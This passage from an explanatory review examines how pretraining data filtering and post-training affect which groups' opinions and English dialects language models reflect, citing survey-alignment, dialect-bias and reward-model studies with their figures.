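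This matters for comparisons between base models, which have had only pretraining, and post-trained ones, which tend to be more certain. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, including davinci (the base version of GPT-3) and text-davinci-003, a post-trained relative. These are some of the scores:

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
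| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The davinci column shows no sign that GPT-3's quality filter passed on the values of the privileged. The reconstruction of that filter slightly favoured school newspapers from richer and better-educated places, yet the base model's answers were slightly closer to those of poorer Americans. This may only be because poorer respondents' answers are more evenly spread, which would put them closer to a model whose answers are also spread out.

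After post-training, OpenAI's models matched the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off people best. Those groups resemble the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, few of whom were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company knows who rated answers for the commercial models. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 99%, and one of those answers was approval of Joe Biden as president. The model reproduced the most common liberal answer but not the range of views among liberals.

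Santurkar and colleagues don't treat a perfect match as the goal, because matching a group could mean copying its racism, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Their questions cover only the United States. Durmus and colleagues extended the approach in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), using 2,556 questions from international surveys. They found that the default answers of a version of Claude were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

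### Does a model need a group's text to know its language?

The most direct test is to remove the text and retrain the model. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did this in *MAPLE*, using English-language news from countries including India, the Philippines, Nigeria and Kenya. They trained eight one-billion-parameter models, each on news from three of four continents. Leaving out any continent raised the model's perplexity on news from that continent and on a test set from all four.

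Leaving out news from the Americas did the least damage, apparently because news from the other continents overlapped with much of it. Text from Africa or Asia was harder to replace with text from elsewhere. Labelling each test article with its country and continent didn't make up for the missing data.

This is good evidence for the first step in the causal chain, and it concerns the kind of English that language identifiers sometimes drop. But a filter seldom removes all of a region's text. The models were also small, the text was all professional journalism, and perplexity on news doesn't measure values.

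There is less evidence that removing text in African American Language (AAL) does harm. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted AAL tweets less well than the FineWeb model did, but no comparable experiment has removed only AAL. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave nine current open models the same reasoning problems in standard English and in AAL. In AAL, accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower and perplexity was roughly 1.75 times as high. The accuracy gap also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

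Elle then calculated how each problem would change a model's weights if the model trained on it. The changes from two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, had a similarity of 0.35, while those from two unrelated problems in standard English had a similarity of 0.57. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard English text had about the same effect as changing the dialect. What a model learns from standard English may therefore carry over poorly to AAL, although unrelated problems in one dataset probably share some wording and format. Elle didn't train any models, so the study can't show whether filters caused the gap.

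Adding text in later training seems to help. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that 22 billion tokens of text in African languages improved Google's Gemma 3 models by more than 10% on translation and on a test of logical inference. *DiaLLM* (2026) cites an experiment in which Khan and colleagues used further pretraining to narrow a performance gap for Québec French, with little harm to other abilities. Both results suggest that developers can repair some of the loss afterwards if the text exists, though neither result is about a variety of English.

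### Do opinions in pretraining data last?

Learning how a group writes is different from reflecting its values, so the next question is whether opinions in pretraining text show up in the model's answers.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to label documents sampled from six training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

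| Training set | Stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | pretraining | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | late pretraining | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining | 2.3 |
| The Pile | pretraining | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3's example answers | post-training | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3's preference data | post-training | 4.5 |

Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' stances, and most of the base models already showed the pattern. This fits the idea that models pick up opinions in pretraining, but a correlation over so few issues doesn't prove it.

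The study also supports the other side of the argument, because the pretraining sets had very similar stances on the eight issues even though their makers had selected and filtered the text differently. Dolmino 3, which is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, has almost the same political balance. Ceron and colleagues conclude that differences in curation may have little effect on a corpus's overall politics. But a left-right scale is a crude measure of values. A corpus could keep its political balance while losing nearly everything Nigerians have written about polygamy or the duties of an eldest son.

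*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on political articles from Wikipedia and another on political articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok. It then measured how often each model ended a debate by adopting a simulated user's view. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to left-wing users. The Grokipedia version was more receptive to right-wing users, especially those on the radical right.

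The text a model learns from can therefore change its politics. But in this case the text was heavily political and was added at the end of training. A quality filter changes the mix of trillions of tokens, most of them not political, and months of other training may follow.

Post-training may not erase such differences. Many developers train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". Another, built on Meta's Llama by the same developer with the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest.

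The underlying base models showed the same difference in their probabilities. In reward models trained for the study, it took about 100,000 human comparisons to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. Even then, a gap remained between those two and a third model, Qwen.

This is the best evidence that something from pretraining survives later training on human preferences. It doesn't show that the pretraining text was responsible, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design and training methods. "Love" and "Freedom" are also far from the values of any group whose text a filter removes.

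### The skew that post-training adds

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes models' political leanings mostly to post-training. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions on questions from a large US election survey. All three base models scored near the political centre, while the post-trained versions scored near the average strong Democrat.

This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found political stances in most base models. The disagreement may partly arise because base models are bad at answering questions. A model that often answers at random will average out near the centre, whatever opinions its training text contains. Ceron and colleagues asked each question in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each, which makes a weak but consistent leaning easier to detect. Post-training may therefore amplify an existing leaning as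 well as add a new one.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's values change during post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model, a small Llama, one on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the other on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers. On questions about immigration, the WildChat copy's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. The Alpaca copy became no more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

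In the next stage, preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage usually changed values little, because the two answers in a typical pair express much the same values. (The effect wasn't always small. With one method, support on the topic of climate change rose by 27 points.)

Post-training can also exaggerate the balance of opinion in its own data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They trained models on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, and calculated

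agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. If the model then gives that answer to 170 of 200 questions, its agreement is 0.85, so it has exaggerated the imbalance by 0.15. With all five training methods, models exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered in training, but less so on new questions. Letting the model reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration.

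Some methods also made the result hard to reverse. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought a one-sided model back to an even split, but DPO, a common form of preference tuning, left the model nearly as one-sided as before, even with balanced data. A group that supplies a minority of the examples may therefore have even less influence than its share of them. But these examples are post-training data, which developers commission or select, and no web filter removed the missing ones.

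### Indian, Nigerian and American users

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, measured how post-training affected performance on three national varieties of English. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model had to guess the word too. Two post-trained versions of the model Mistral improved by these amounts:

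| Players | Mistral SFT | OpenChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | +29.3 points | +36.3 points |
| Nigerian | +20.3 points | +27.9 points |
| Indian | +15.2 points | +20.3 points |

Scores rose for every variety of English, but they rose most for American English. Across the models tested, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning added little.

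Post-training didn't necessarily create the gap. Before post-training, Mistral guessed only about 8% of the words, whoever was playing, so a difference could hardly have shown. Pretraining could have left the model with a weaker grasp of Indian English that became visible only once the model could play the game.

Ryan and colleagues also compared models' answers with surveys from seven countries, using 245 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. Post-training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but made no clear difference relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany and Australia. These measures are relative, so a model could have moved closer to Nigerian opinion too, but by less than it moved towards American opinion.

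### Prejudice against dialect

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write. In the best-known study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models matched texts in AAL and standard English and asked them to judge the writers. The models assigned writers of AAL less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Post-training had taught models to describe Black people favourably when race was mentioned, but it hadn't removed this covert prejudice.

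Later work has found related effects in newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models label the sentiment of social media posts in African American Language and in standard English. To exclude translation errors, it kept only posts whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts still received a different label in standard English. A different label isn't always a sign of prejudice, since translating a post into standard English can alter its tone as well as its grammar.

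Something similar might affect learners of English. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, showed that a simple classifier can tell from a model's internal activity whether the model associates a message with a warm or cold, competent or incompetent writer. These associations helped predict how good the model's reply would be and how much it would hedge. When they asked a Llama model for a message from a "caring, unintelligent" user, it wrote "i dont no alot bout computors". A model that links misspellings with low intelligence could give a learner a worse answer, but Deas and McKeown did not test learners' writing.

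Reward models could spread this kind of prejudice because developers use their scores to train chatbots. *DiaLLM* cites a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models steer answers towards White Mainstream English. Elle's newer results are less consistent. Ten reward models were given the same problem in each dialect, with the same correct answer. Eight had a statistically significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. They tended to score the answer higher when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in AAL, though all the differences were small.

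The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Elle changed the dialect of the question but kept the answer fixed, so that result can't show how a reward model would score an answer written in AAL, which matters most for whether a chatbot learns to avoid the dialect.

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model on 554 opinion questions about countries, taken from Reddit. It rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States, but the chatbot trained with it didn't pick up this bias.

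Missing text is probably not the main cause of dialect prejudice. A model can learn to associate AAL with crime or low-paid work from the pages that remain, including pages by people who don't speak it. Adding more AAL text would probably help only if it showed the dialect in ordinary use, not in adverts and song lyrics.

### Would restoring the text change anything?

Restoring a small group's text would hardly affect the opinions a model gives by default. About 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2 carry an AAL label. Suppose 80% of those documents support some policy and 50% of the rest do. Support in the whole corpus is then 50.05%. Deleting every AAL document lowers it to 50%, a change no opinion test could detect.

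The loss could matter much more when someone asks for the group's view. A model can't infer what AAL speakers think about the policy from the corpus average, and the deleted pages may have been some of its best evidence. Studies of filtering should therefore test how well a model describes a group's opinions on request, as well as which opinions it gives by default.

Prompting can partly change whose values a model reflects. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. Most models' answers then matched the group's somewhat better, but the groups they had matched worst by default were generally still matched less well than others. Those models are from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones follow instructions far better.

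A prompt also works better if the model learned where its texts came from. Mukherjee and colleagues kept each article's web address, country and continent in some of their training data. On a test of national opinions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with these labels and told the country in the prompt scored 8.4 points higher than a model with no labels in training or in the prompt. With 1 billion parameters, the gain was only 1.3 points. Most pipelines remove web addresses, so even text that passes the filters loses information that would help a model connect it to a place.

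Another objection to the whole argument is that people don't need non-standard English to express non-Western views. A Lagos newspaper editorial in standard English may contain more information about Nigerian politics than many casual posts in Pidgin, and the filters discussed earlier don't consistently penalise such pages. The objection is strong for public debate but weaker for everyday life, because some local knowledge evidently doesn't reach a model through English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and found that, although they are generally more proficient in English, nearly all have better access to a place's cultural knowledge in its own language. *MSQA* (2026) points the same way in a small comparison of French models, but the models differed in too many other respects to settle the matter.

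A dialect does not come with a fixed set of values. Speakers of AAL disagree about religion, policing and taxes, as other people do, and most pages in any dialect express no view on such things. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to support teams from coastal parts of the United States and another to support southern teams. The researchers expected each model to adopt its region's politics, but neither did, and the two gave broadly similar political answers. This is weak evidence, because loyalty to a team is a much weaker cue than a whole way of writing, but it is a reason not to assume that any text linked to a group carries the group's values.

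### Asking more people

If post-training has the larger effect on values, people who want a say in those values should care more about who takes part in it. Developers have traditionally relied on small pools of paid raters. Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset (2024) instead collected about 8,000 conversations with language models from people in 75 countries, along with information about each rater. The models' rankings depended partly on who did the rating. PRISM has also supplied better test questions, such as the 550 in Bhatia and colleagues' study, which are on subjects that participants had chosen to raise.

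Recruiting more varied raters isn't enough if the answers they choose between express similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models did. A rater in India who dislikes the values in both answers can't express that by picking one. They also found that prompting a model to produce deliberately different answers made it easier to learn the range of people's preferences, and they used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues found a similar problem in standard preference data, where the preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same values.

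Developers then have to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a chatbot that encourages adult children to live with their parents and 40% prefer one that encourages independence. If training pushes the model to give the majority's answer every time, the 40% have no effect on the result, even though they took part. If this is treated as a question with two answers, that model would score 0.6 on Santurkar and colleagues' measure of alignment with the raters as a group. A model that gave each answer as often as raters preferred it would score 1, though a user who wants advice might prefer one that explained both views.
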